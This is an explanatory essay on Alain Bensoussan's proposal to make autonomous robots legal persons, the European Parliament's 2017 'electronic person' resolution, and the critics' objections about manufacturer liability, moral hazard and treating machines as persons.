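# Objections to Alain Bensoussan's proposal for robot legal personality, and Bensoussan's replies

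## What did Bensoussan propose, and who objected?

Alain Bensoussan is a Paris lawyer who has worked on technology since computer law was new in France. Since 2013 he has argued that autonomous robots should be legal persons, much as companies are. He calls this new kind of person the *personne robot*, or robot person. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a similar idea, the "electronic person". In an open letter in April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law, medicine and ethics urged the Commission to drop it. Most of these critics were responding to Parliament's text rather than Bensoussan's. The two differ, so it helps to know which one each objection addresses.

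### Persons, things and companies

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued in one's own name. French law distinguishes persons, who have this capacity, from things, which persons own and use. Because a thing cannot owe money, someone hurt when a ladder collapses under them has to claim against a person. That may be the producer, under product liability (the producer's duty to compensate for damage from a defective product, without proof of fault), or whoever had the use, direction and control of the ladder, under the French rule of keeper's liability. A robot, however capable, is currently a thing too.

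The law recognises natural persons, who have legal personality because they are human, and corporate persons (*personnes morales*), such as companies, associations and trade unions, which have it because it is useful. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) traces corporate personality to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. A company can own a building, hold a bank account, sue a supplier and win damages for harm to its reputation. It is liable for its own debts, and in the usual forms of company shareholders risk only the money they put in. Human representatives sign and speak for it. Bensoussan, like others who argue that a non-human can be a legal person, started from this example.

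### The robot person

Bensoussan's first column on the subject was cautious. It appeared in the magazine *Planète Robots* in January 2013, and his firm, Lexing, keeps it online. He wrote that giving robots the rights of human beings (property, privacy, the vote) made no sense as things stood. He found it hard to imagine a criminally liable robot, since this would presuppose discernment and constant control over its own acts. Civil liability looked just as difficult to him, because he doubted that an android could answer for damage except through its master, as a child does through its parents. He suggested a status comparable "in some sort" to that of corporate persons, but only as "une voie à explorer", a path to explore.

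Bensoussan added the details of his proposal later, in stages. His draft charter of ten articles, *Charte des droits des robots* (Bensoussan, 2014), declared the robot a legal person with rights and duties and gave it a name, an identification number, capital and a legal representative. The fifth version, from September 2015, called the robot an "artificial being" and specified that its representative could be a human being or a company. By June 2017, when he gave *Interview d'Alain Bensoussan, Avocat spécialiste du droit numérique* (Auvray, 2017), he had added an IP address, the number that identifies a device on a network.

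In *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être* (2020), an interview in Planète Robots, where he was publishing director, Bensoussan dated the name, the number and the IP address back to the 2013 column, but none of them appears there. This small error makes the proposal look more settled in 2013 than it was, and it obscures that Bensoussan then shared some of the doubts his critics would later raise.

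Most of these attributes can be explained by analogy with a company. A name and a number let a victim identify the robot that did the damage. Capital gives the robot something to pay with, and the representative acts for it, as a director acts for a company. Bensoussan set no minimum for the capital in the 2014 charter, but he expected natural or corporate persons to provide it.

Bensoussan bases the proposal on three principles: responsibility, traceability and dignity. Traceability is the most concrete. The 2014 charter requires manufacturing documents to be kept for the robot's working life and five years beyond, and a record of every operation to be kept for one month, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Dignity is harder to define. In 2014 it covered only the personal data stored in the robot, which in practice protects the people the data are about. In Lexing's *Les droits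 de l'homme de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), Bensoussan defined "digital dignity" as a ban on using AI to violate human dignity. By 2020 he was also talking about a different idea, protecting robots themselves from mistreatment.

Responsibility has moved around the most:

- In 2014 he presumed the user liable, and placed behind the user, in order, those who had funded the robot's capital, the owner, and the designer of the intelligent systems.
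- In July 2015, in an interview with a leading French law review, Bensoussan (2015), in *Droit des robots*, put the supplier of the artificial intelligence first, then the user, then the owner. The manufacturer would still answer for safety defects.
- In March 2017 he made the robot itself liable to the victim in principle.
- In 2020 he went back to a cascade, in which the designer would not necessarily be the one to pay.
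- In June 2021, speaking to Rozenfeld (2021), in *IA : pour un droit de rupture*, he wanted the robot liable without fault, as a corporate person can be, with insurance to pay the victim.

So there is no single answer to the question of who pays under Bensoussan's scheme. It depends on the year.

His reason for wanting a new category has changed less. In the 2015 interview, he said that a robot belongs between persons and things because it has a kind of freedom if it can make its own rules, even within limits that humans set. In Lexing's *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité*, a column from 2017, he wrote that robots are more than objects because they make decisions, but are not lesser humans, since they have neither consciousness nor feeling. He also conceded in 2015 that existing rules could probably handle most of the robots then in use, and called the robot person a concept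 of anticipation. A text from Lexing (2020) sets out the scheme most neatly, with a "general" legal personality for humans, a "particular" one for companies and a "singular" one for robots.

In the 2021 interview, Bensoussan predicted that robots would have the equivalent of an autonomous legal personality within ten years. Half of that time has passed, and *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law does not yet have even a general liability regime specific to AI. The Commission formally withdrew its proposed directive in October 2025. Bensoussan also told Rozenfeld that legal personality, electronic personality and a new body of law were all "a bit the same thing", but he was too quick to equate them.

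### What Parliament asked for

The electronic person came out of the work of Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group. As rapporteur for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, she drafted the text and steered it through. Her draft, Delvaux (2016), *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dates from 31 May 2016. Parliament adopted the final version, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. In the EU, the Commission writes legislative proposals and Parliament can only request them. The resolution was such a request, not a law or a draft of one.

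The disputed words are in paragraph 59, where Parliament asked the Commission, when assessing the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". It gave six examples. The first five are about money: compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for makers and users who pay into the fund or jointly insure, a choice between one general fund and several, and a public register that links each robot to its fund by a number. The sixth, 59(f), is to create "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". Under it, the most advanced of the autonomous robots, at a minimum, might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

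In paragraph 56, Parliament noted that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The annex, which sets out what Parliament wanted in the directive, covers registration, insurance and a fund, but not electronic personhood.

Bensoussan's robot person has capital, a representative and some sort of dignity, whereas Parliament's electronic person has a duty to pay and, in paragraph 59(f) at least, no stated source of money. Bensoussan's charter covers any robot that decides and moves autonomously and works with people. Parliament began with the most sophisticated robots, though it left open extending the status to others that decide autonomously or deal independently with third parties. By 2018 Bensoussan wanted the law to catch up without further delay, while Parliament was considering the status for the long run. Parliament's registration number resembles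 something in his charter, but it identifies the robot's fund and does not require a new kind of person.

Bensoussan has tended to describe the resolution as closer to his own position than it is. In July 2018, in Planète Robots' *Réflexions sur la personne robot*, he opened by saying that it had all started with a Commission proposal to grant robots legal personality. The Commission had made no such proposal, though his next sentence does lead back to Delvaux's report and the resolution, so a careful reader could work out the real order of events. The 2020 interview is more misleading. In it he said that Parliament had "consecrated" his idea in 2017 by taking the view that some robots could acquire a status with rights and obligations. Parliament had only put the idea last on a list of things to study, and 59(f) gives electronic persons a duty and no rights.

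Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher who opposes the robot person, told the journalist Aimar that Bensoussan had influenced Delvaux's proposal, but did not say how he knew. In Leaders League's *There is no way a robot should be treated like a human* (2018), Delvaux named two experts, Bensoussan and a Professor Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, who had proposed using an "e-personality" to raise a fund for victims where nobody could be held liable for an accident. She did not say that she had taken the idea from either of them, but she knew that Bensoussan had proposed it, which makes Ganascia's account likely.

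### The critics

One of the sharpest critics was Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, whom Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned to study Delvaux's draft. In her study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, completed in October 2016, she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" (Nevejans, 2016). She argued that a company can act in law only through the human beings behind it. If a human also stands behind the robot, making the robot a legal person is pointless, and if nobody does, a machine without will or consciousness would have to act in law by itself. She thought that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would serve victims better.

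The draft she read went further than the text Parliament passed. As she quotes it, the draft gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", without the later qualifier "in the long run". It also reduced other people's responsibility as the robot's autonomy grew, whereas the adopted paragraph 56 increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. Parliament had therefore met part of her complaint by the time it voted. It is hard to tell how much she influenced this, since six other committees had also given opinions. She never mentions Bensoussan in her argument against robot personality. She writes of "advocates of the legal personality option", whose picture of robots comes, in her view, from novels and films.

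But 59(f) stayed in, and in early 2018 Nevejans took the dispute outside Parliament. The Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and she feared it might include legal personality for robots. In her call for signatures, she said she had modelled her open letter on one of Elon Musk's (Nevejans, *AI and Robotics*, 2018). She wrote it in March, according to one of the signatories (RENFORCE Blog, *Legal Status of Robots*, 2018), and it is dated 5 April.

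Nevejans had just over 100 signatories when she sent out the call. Delcker counted 156 from 14 countries on 11 April, and Hansens (2018), in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, reported 162 two days later. UP' Magazine, a French publication, later gave 220, and by 8 June there were 257. Euronews (2018) described them as coming from robotics, artificial intelligence, law, medical science and ethics, and some were company heads. They included Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, and Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, whom TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) singled out. The signatories called the electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They held that neither the natural person nor the corporate person could serve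 as its model, because the first would bring human rights with it and the second needs humans to represent and direct it. Nevejans told Delcker that the status would also erase manufacturers' responsibility.

Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had asked for a study of what a legal status would imply. She was right about what the resolution says. She herself preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. She also said the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. Nevejans is probably one of the contributors she meant.

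The complaint about selective reading is justified against the call for signatures, in which Nevejans quoted 59(f) but left out paragraph 56 and the opening words of paragraph 59, but not against the signatory who wrote on the RENFORCE Blog. That signatory cited paragraph 56 and noted that Parliament had asked only for an analysis, but signed anyway because they thought 59(f) should have rested on much more thorough study of robotics. The worry about rights also had a basis in the wording of the 2016 draft, although that wording did not specify *human* rights.

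Few critics address Bensoussan by name. Ganascia does, and fairly describes him as wanting a legal fiction for the sake of victims, without claiming that robots are conscious. Ganascia still thinks it is a bad idea, because someone has to trace the fault back to the human who can correct it. Pascal Alix, a lawyer whom Aimar interviewed alongside him, rejects both the robot person and the electronic person. UP' Magazine's *Faut-il un droit des robots* also names Bensoussan and calls the approach premature, citing humanoid robots' performance at football.

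Bensoussan took the open letter as an objection to his own idea, though it was directed at Parliament's. He replied in his July 2018 column that a legal status for robots was in no way meant to make the intelligent machine the equal of man, "and still less" to clear manufacturers of their responsibilities.

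## Would robot personhood let manufacturers escape responsibility?

Bensoussan denied that legal personality for robots would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The fear is that if a robot is a legal person, and the law holds it liable for the damage it does, the victim would claim against the robot and could collect only what the robot owns. The manufacturer would then pay less than it does today, or nothing, and would have less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

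The objection's weak point is its assumption that a manufacturer would pay less if the robot were liable. Making one person liable does not in itself release anyone else. An employee who injures someone at work is a person in law, yet the employer usually has to pay. Manufacturers would escape only if a further rule made the robot's liability replace theirs or made claims against them harder to win. Gizmodo missed this when it noted that corporate personality protects a company's owners and employees, and asked whether it would likewise absolve the makers and owners of robots. The comparison works better for owners than for makers, because a firm that sells a faulty boiler to a company is still liable for the boiler, even though the company is a person in law.

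### The critics' case

Nevejans treated it as certain that manufacturers would escape responsibility, telling Delcker for an April 2018 Politico article that "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey thought this was also the purpose, and called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Both were talking about the electronic person, and neither mentioned Bensoussan.

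Sharkey's accusation has some support in the same article. Delcker reported that some manufacturers and their affiliates were pushing for the change, though he named none of them. He summed up the advocates' case as giving legal status to robots "rather than burden their manufacturers or owners". Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told him that the current model, in which the manufacturer, the owner or both are liable, would become defunct once robots were fully autonomous. So at least some supporters did want the robot's liability to replace the manufacturer's. The accusation fits Parliament's text less well, because paragraph 59(f) leaves open whether anyone besides the electronic person would be liable. Delvaux told Delcker that she wanted a robot to remain a machine with a human backing it.

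According to the RENFORCE Blog, the open letter also disputed the assumption behind wanting a robot defendant, that no human could be held liable for an "autonomous" or "self-learning" robot. If the letter is right, the victim already has someone to sue, and a liable robot could only join or replace that defendant.

In June 2019 the Commission's independent advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, sided with the critics in *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). ALLAI, an organisation whose founders contributed to the report, gives the recommendation in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, as "Refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots". Bensoussan quoted the group's reasons in French in his August 2019 column, which is available on Lexing's website. The group considered legal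 personality fundamentally incompatible with human agency and responsibility, and thought it posed a significant risk of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV similarly warned in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026) that legal personality for AI risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving injured people to confront a faceless entity.

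### Bensoussan's replies

In July 2018, Bensoussan denied that the status had anything to do with clearing manufacturers. His denial was about the status's purpose, so it answers Sharkey but not Nevejans, who was talking about its effect. A law can relieve manufacturers without anyone intending it to. Bensoussan went on to borrow Delvaux's account of the aim, which was to clarify complicated legislation so that victims could receive compensation. The question of whether the robot or the manufacturer would be liable for an incident appears under one of the photographs in Planète Robots, but Bensoussan left it unanswered.

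In an August 2019 column, after quoting the moral hazard warning, Bensoussan asked whether such fears were not more fantasy than objective analysis. He argued that robots would not have the same rights and duties as humans, and that people and robots would need special rules to live together, including rules on liability. This does not address the moral hazard, which is financial. A robot with no human rights could still take on a debt that its manufacturer would otherwise owe. The column also repeats his proposal to give robots their own assets, and separate assets are part of what makes the moral hazard possible.

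Bensoussan gave his fullest answer in November 2020, when Piveteau (2020), in *Relation Homme-Robot*, asked him whether legal personality might relieve manufacturers and users of responsibility. He replied that manufacturers are responsible only for the robot's *raison d'être*, by which he meant the code that allows it to make decisions, and not for how those decisions are then arranged. Users are responsible for the training they give. He gave the example of a self-driving car that can park on its own after its user has followed instructions to train it by repeating the same route fifty times. If the records prove that the user did not do the training, the user is liable. He added that the future would not rest on robots alone being liable to humans.

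The last remark counts in his favour, because it rules out the crudest way for manufacturers to use robot personhood as a shield. But the rest of the answer concedes part of what he had denied two years earlier. The two statements are consistent only if the manufacturers' "responsibilities" in 2018 already meant responsibility for code only. Product liability covers the safety of the whole product, so in that case his denial was much weaker than it seemed.

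The line between the code and the arrangement of decisions is also unclear. In a car that learns, the manufacturer decides how many repetitions are enough, what the car may change about its own behaviour, and what it does when a child is standing where nobody stood during training. The car can therefore learn something dangerous even if no line of code contains a mistake. Bensoussan's other example in the interview shows how narrow his test could be. He told Piveteau that if a cyclist crosses when the traffic rules programmed into the robot forbid it, the robot's failure to anticipate this is a mistaken prediction set off by the cyclist's offence, not a malfunction. Most people would expect a self-driving car to cope with cyclists who break the rules. If the manufacturer does not have to answer for that failure, it escapes an important responsibility.

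Bensoussan's idea of a "cascade" makes the manufacturer's position harder to determine. A cascade is an ordered list of people who may have to pay, each liable only if the claim does not stop with those before them. In a column from early 2015 on Lexing's site, the designer of the robot's artificial intelligence came first and was automatically liable for having helped create the robot, followed by the manufacturer, the owner or the user. This order largely exposed the designer to liability rather than shielding them. Bensoussan still put the AI's supplier first that July, but no longer did by 2020. The critics of 2018 would have had a weaker case against the 2015 cascade than against the later one.

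Bensoussan has not settled when a claim passes from one person on the list to the next. If it passes only when the first person cannot pay, each extra name gives the victim another chance of being paid. But if it passes whenever someone shows that they did their own job properly, everyone on the list can avoid liability, leaving the victim with only the robot to claim against.

Bensoussan believes that manufacturers already escape responsibility. In an early column on Lexing's site, he listed the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer, the user and the robot as potentially responsible, and saw a gap in liability wherever nobody could work out which of them was. He illustrated the gap for Voyer (2017), in *Accusé BXV 2000, levez-vous!*, with the imagined trial of a self-driving car that swerves between two reckless drivers and kills a pregnant woman in the oncoming lane. He said that,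 without a law to apply, the court would find the car "guilty but not liable" and acquit it. But an acquittal ends only the criminal case. The woman's family would bring a separate claim for compensation against people or companies, so the story does not show that they would go unpaid.

In the early column, Bensoussan also advised manufacturers that they could sell robots as experimental versions, as products classed as dangerous, or only to other professionals. He warned that selling to inexperienced members of the public might make the general liability rules apply, with consequences that were sometimes unsuitable. It is legitimate for a lawyer to advise businesses on limiting their liability, but the advice suggests that he thought the ordinary rules too burdensome for them in some cases.

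Bensoussan went further in 2021, after a French ordinance that April placed liability on the manufacturer while a car drives itself. He told Rozenfeld that this made sense as an interim measure for compensating victims, but was arbitrary and could not last. (In a later column he described the same reform as a change to criminal liability, which is separate from compensating victims.) He argued that two cars from one manufacturer will behave differently if one learns in London and the other in Paris or Mexico City. This is a poor reason for releasing the manufacturer from liability, since the manufacturer chose to sell a car that changes after the sale. It is also doubtful that cars learn separately in this way, since companies such as Waymo and Tesla train their driving software centrally and install the same version on many cars. In the same interview he praised Nevada's law on self-driving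 cars as common sense because it holds liable whoever puts the car on the road. If that means the manufacturer, he was praising the same rule he called arbitrary in France.

Bensoussan (2022), in *La conduite autonome de niveau 3*, repeated the 2018 denial almost word for word. There is no need to doubt his sincerity, but by then he had said that manufacturers are responsible only for code, and that the law making them responsible for a self-driving car was a stopgap.

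### The car trained fifty times

Bensoussan's own example, with hypothetical figures added, can serve as an illustration. A car is a robot person with €30,000 of capital. Records prove that its owner has driven the route fifty times, as instructed. While parking itself, the car hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to €200,000.

| Rule | The car's capital pays | Who bears the other €170,000 |
|---|---|---|
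| The robot alone is liable | €30,000 | The pedestrian |
| The manufacturer is liable alongside the robot | €30,000 | The manufacturer |
| The robot alone is liable, with compulsory insurance | €30,000 | The insurer, if the policy covers that much |

If the robot alone is liable, the pedestrian loses 85% of the compensation. A higher minimum capital would help, but covering this accident in full would mean setting aside €200,000 for every car. Cameron, a lawyer quoted on the website of the law firm Pinsent Masons, raised the same problem more generally, asking where a new legal person would get the assets or funding to meet civil claims.

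If the manufacturer is also liable, the pedestrian can recover full compensation as long as the manufacturer is solvent and its liability covers what the car has learned. Under the rule Bensoussan gave in 2020, the manufacturer owes nothing if the code is sound, and the owner owes nothing because they completed the training, so the pedestrian again gets only €30,000. If the owner had stopped after forty runs, they could owe the €170,000, which few private motorists could pay without insurance.

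Since 2021 Bensoussan has wanted the robot to carry compulsory insurance, which solves the pedestrian's problem but not necessarily that of moral hazard. Suppose that an extra sensor costs €100 per car and would prevent one accident like this for every 1,000 cars sold. A manufacturer that has to pay the full €200,000 for each accident saves an average of €200 per car by fitting the sensor, so it is worth fitting. If the robot alone is liable and the manufacturer has put up the €30,000 of capital, the saving falls to €30, which is less than the sensor costs. If the owner put up the capital, the manufacturer saves nothing. Safety regulations and the fear of bad publicity would still give the manufacturer some reason to fit the sensor, but the threat of paying damages no longer would.

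Insurance restores that threat only if the cost gets back to the manufacturer. Insurers might charge less to cover cars that have the sensor, so buyers would pay more for those cars. Or an insurer that has paid the pedestrian might sue the manufacturer to recover the money, but it can't do this if the robot alone is liable.

The strength of the objection depends mostly on whether the robot's liability is added to the manufacturer's or replaces it, and on whether the manufacturer is liable for what the robot learns as well as for its code. The size of the robot's capital and insurance policy matters a great deal to the victim, but affects the manufacturer's incentives much less. Nevejans was too quick to assume that robot personhood would automatically remove manufacturers' responsibility, because a robot could be a legal person while its manufacturer remained fully liable. But she is largely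 right about the scheme as Bensoussan has described it since 2020. He could meet most of the objection by adding an article to his charter that keeps the manufacturer liable for learned behaviour and lets the robot's insurer recover from the manufacturer.

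## Does the proposal treat machines as human?

Many of Bensoussan's critics would object even if his proposal kept manufacturers fully liable, because they think the law should not call a machine a person. Some doubt that a machine can do what persons do in law, and others worry about how the change would affect human beings.

### Nevejans's dilemma

In her 2016 study of Delvaux's draft, Nevejans began with two reasons for making something a legal person. The first is that it resembles humans, as campaigners for animals argue when they say that some animals are conscious and can suffer. Nevejans acknowledged that Delvaux had not made this claim about robots. The second reason is practical, as when the law makes a company a person so that it can have a legal life. But Nevejans stressed that this life always comes from a human being, without whom the company is "a mere empty shell".

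Nevejans argued that if a human being is behind the robot, that human represents the electronic person as a director represents a company, and Parliament would have built an elaborate mechanism "to produce such a pointless result". If nobody is behind it, the robot must act in law by itself, and she could not see how "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will" could do that. She thought Delvaux was leaning towards the second option, because the draft mentioned holding machines responsible for their own acts and omissions.

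The first half of this dilemma would also imply that ordinary companies are pointless, since they all have humans behind them. Yet companies are useful because their money is separate from those humans' money. A robot's legal personality might or might not be useful in the same way, but having a human representative doesn't make it pointless. The first half is the one that applies to Bensoussan's proposal, because his charter gives every robot a representative.

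The second half of the objection conflates signing a contract, which legally requires a will, with owing compensation, which doesn't. Under the French civil code, people who cause damage while mentally disordered still have to pay for it, and a newborn baby can own a house. A lack of consciousness therefore doesn't stop anyone from holding property or owing damages, as long as someone else handles the legal formalities.

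Nevejans has a stronger objection to a robot that is supposed to run its own legal affairs, although she still overstated it. She thought that no robot could act in law without a human controlling it, and she did not expect this to change soon. But Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, observed that machines could already send bids, accept offers, negotiate deals and execute contracts. They could do this without being persons because the law deals with the humans who use them.

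She also asked which rights would come with the new status, and whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot could insist on a salary before looking after an elderly person. The question was fair, because the draft provided for "specific rights" for electronic persons without listing them. But legal personality does not carry a fixed set of rights. A company, for example, can own property and sue without being entitled to holidays.

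### The open letter's three models

The open letter of April 2018 took three existing models in turn and rejected each as a basis for a robot's legal status.

The signatories argued that if a robot's legal status were modelled on that of a natural person, the robot "would then hold human rights", such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. They said this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, but did not explain why. A commentary on the RENFORCE Blog presumed the reasons were that robots do not share the history and philosophy behind human rights, and that their rights might restrict those of people. James Hughes, a sociologist, told Gizmodo that the argument was "circular and nonsensical" because it amounts to saying that granting human rights violates human rights. He added that if the signatories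 meant that robots' rights might conflict with ours, the same is true of all rights.

Hughes is right about the wording. Slama, in *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, notes that companies already hold some fundamental rights, so the law has no general rule that only humans can have them. The argument also doesn't apply to Parliament's proposal or Bensoussan's. Parliament had asked about a "specific" status, and Bensoussan had written in 2013 that giving robots the rights of humans made no sense.

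The letter's signatories object that a corporate person implies humans who represent and direct it, "and this is not the case for a robot". The last model is the Anglo-American trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. In the English version of the letter in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories call this regime "extremely complex" and say it needs very specialised skills and would not solve the question of liability. "More importantly", they add, it would still imply a human being "as a last resort", the trustee, who would be responsible for managing the robot.

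These two objections look contradictory. The company model is said to fail because there is no human behind a robot, and the trust because there would be one. The objections make sense as the two halves of Nevejans's dilemma, but each model now faces only one half, so the argument is weaker than it was in 2016. Bensoussan can answer the objection to the company model by pointing to the representative in his proposal. Most critics want a human to remain responsible, so it is odd for them to object to the trust for keeping one, unless they mean only that the trust would add nothing.

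The letter's argument is also by elimination, so it holds only if the list of models it rejects is complete. Bensoussan wanted a new category, so he could accept all three rejections and keep his proposal. Pagallo adds an older model that the signatories left out. In Roman law slaves were things, but they could do business using a *peculium*, a fund their master allowed them to manage. Pagallo uses this example to distinguish legal persons from what he calls accountable agents, which can create rights and obligations without being persons. He doesn't recommend returning to Roman law, but the example shows that a legal system can give some of the functions Bensoussan wants for robots to something it still classifies as a thing.

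### Persons and things

The law professor Grégoire Loiseau put the French doctrinal objection most harshly. The title of his 2018 article calls legal personality for robots "une monstruosité juridique", a legal monstrosity. Slama traces the phrase to a 2015 article by Loiseau, along with a warning that robot personality would drag us into "une spirale schizophrénique", a schizophrenic spiral. Bensoussan had been promoting the robot person for two years by then, but Delvaux had not yet published her draft, so Loiseau's objection did not begin as a reaction to Parliament.

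By schizophrenia he means treating a robot as a person and a thing at once. According to Rouvière (2018), in *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité*, Loiseau finds this contradictory even if the personality is purely technical. It is a good objection to Bensoussan, who gives the robot both its own capital and an owner. The owner can presumably sell, lend or scrap the robot. If the robot is a person, the owner is doing these things to a person, who may have a representative able to object. Pascal Alix told Aimar that your robot could sue you if you harmed it. The problem doesn't arise with companies, because shareholders own shares rather than the company itself. A robot has only one body, and Bensoussan would have to say whether that body belongs to the robot or to its owner.

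Loiseau also believes the real aim is ideological. He sees legal personality for robots as part of a movement that has already given companies fundamental rights and recognised animals as sentient. He thinks this movement suits transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings with technology, and he expects it to end in people being ranked by how technologically advanced they are. This is speculation about motives, and a supporter who only wants victims to be compensated need not answer it.

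Rouvière, who teaches law at Aix-Marseille, developed a subtler worry from Loiseau's article. He argued that legal categories tend to bring about what they declare. Once robots have legal personality, people will say that they are persons because they have it, and lawyers will use it to draw new analogies. He knew that the law had already extended personality far beyond humans. An Indian idol has gone to court to recover property, and in 1991 the Court of Appeal in London accepted an appeal in the name of the god Shiva over a statuette. Everyone understands that an idol's personality is a fiction, but the fiction is easier to believe with robots because they imitate human actions.

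The example of companies gives this prediction some support, since they became persons for practical reasons and now have fundamental rights as well. But Rouvière's examples include no case in which creating a new legal person reduced the standing of human beings. He imagined robots claiming a right to moderate wear, careful maintenance and a reasonable working life, and said readers could smile at this as long as a robot could not draft a lawsuit and summon its owner. Language models can now draft the lawsuit, but robots still lack the right to bring it, which legal personality would give them.

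French jurists disagree about where the line between persons and things comes from. Frison-Roche (2017), in *La disparition de la distinction de jure*, argued that the law creates this line and that it protects the weak, because without it weak human beings become the things of strong ones. Rouvière (2018), in *Robots et mères-porteuses*, shared her concern but thought that the legal line follows a natural one. If only the law separates persons from things, he asked, what could we say against a law that did the opposite? On Frison-Roche's view, a parliament could create the robot person but ought to refuse, while on Rouvière's it would also be mistaken about the natural difference between persons and things.

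### Did lawmakers overrate robots?

The roboticists who signed the open letter also objected on factual grounds. They wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the case for electronic persons rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". They added that its supporters had a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning, and a view of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational press announcements.

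Critics could point to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017. Its interviewers were impressed, but *Robot as Legal Person* (Avila Negri, 2021) describes a machine that follows a simple algorithm and takes most of its statements from a prepared text. The French AI researcher Laurence Devillers called the episode a "dangerous bluff".

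Corval (2023), in *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, found the same impatience in eight interviews he held in 2019 with French roboticists and theorists of robotics. Most of them blamed illusions about robots on science fiction, the complexity of the machines and poor reporting. They thought experts should teach the public how robots work. According to Corval, opponents of robot rights present the robot as an elaborate tool, not fundamentally different from a coffee machine or a vacuum cleaner. Everyone he interviewed defended a boundary between humans and machines. Even Jérôme Monceau, the most open of them, who saw robots as human communities in the making, would not give up the separation between robots' rights and ours.

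The interviewees made claims about both robots' abilities and human dignity, but they were experts only on the first. They knew what robots could do in 2019. Most of them also feared that valuing robots would lower human dignity, but they knew no more about that than anyone else. We also can't generalize from eight loosely structured conversations to French roboticists as a whole.

The factual part is out of date. Engineers now run some robots on large AI models that learn from examples, and such a robot can often follow instructions that its programmers never anticipated, so the comparison with a coffee machine no longer works. A robot whose behaviour its makers did not spell out in advance is no longer science fiction. Nevejans doubted that a robot could become a legal actor within ten to fifteen years, a period that ends between 2026 and 2031.

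However, following instructions is not evidence of consciousness, and most of the legal objections do not depend on robots being clumsy. Desmoulin Canselier, in *Les intelligences non humaines et le droit*, points out that legal personality does not rest on intelligence. Under the proposal, even a brilliant robot would be both owned and a person, so Loiseau's objection that this is a contradiction still applies. Rouvière's worry gets stronger as robots improve, because the fiction becomes more convincing. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) also rejects legal personality for AI today, arguing that a status built on our habit of seeing human traits in machines "would rest on illusion".

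Desmoulin Canselier's point also weakens Bensoussan's case. If intelligence does not make anything a person, the progress of AI cannot show that robots deserve to be persons. Yet in July 2018 he wrote in Planète Robots that robots need a legal category aligned with their capacities. As evidence, he cited a robot painting a Rembrandt, a victory over a go champion, and IBM's Watson, which he said diagnosed 90% of tongue cancers when oncologists spotted only 50%. The signatories were complaining about this kind of press announcement.

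### Companies and rivers

Bensoussan's main reply is that a person in law need not be human. As he put it in 2018, humans are persons, but not all persons are humans. In a 2017 column on Lexing's site, he wrote that nothing in principle prevents the creation of a new legal personality, and that corporate personality proves this. He added that this would not make machines the equals of humans, a point he repeated after the open letter.

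This is right, and it answers much of the criticism. Alix told Aimar that the notion of a person is inseparable from consciousness, but a moment later he listed states, associations and companies among the persons the law recognises. The open letter, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports, cited a UNESCO commission's view that it is "highly counter-intuitive" to call machines persons when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency, but companies lack all of these too.

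The analogy with companies is weaker on the question of who makes decisions. The people who represent a company also run it, or choose those who do, so a court that orders the company to pay puts pressure on someone who can change its behaviour. Bensoussan's representative might sign documents for a car without influencing how it steers. *Should Robots Have Standing?* reports a related criticism from Avila Negri, that lawmakers copied the corporate precedent without considering how companies are embodied.

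Companies also exist for a different purpose. In 2020 Bensoussan told Planète Robots that nineteenth-century lawmakers gave the company a personality separate from its members' so that investors could pool their money. A robot has no members and no money to pool. Bensoussan had already conceded in 2015 that the reasons for creating the two kinds of legal person need not match, "les enjeux étant largement différents" (the issues being largely different). Company law shows that the law can give personality to something that isn't human, but he needs another argument for giving it to robots.

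*Human Indignity* (2018) summarises an argument by the American law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki that anyone can confer legal personality on an algorithm by putting it in control of a limited liability company. If they are right, part of the analogy holds after all, because Nevejans and the open letter were wrong to say that a company always needs humans to direct it. But this would not help Bensoussan much, since a robot that can already act through a company has less need of a status of its own.

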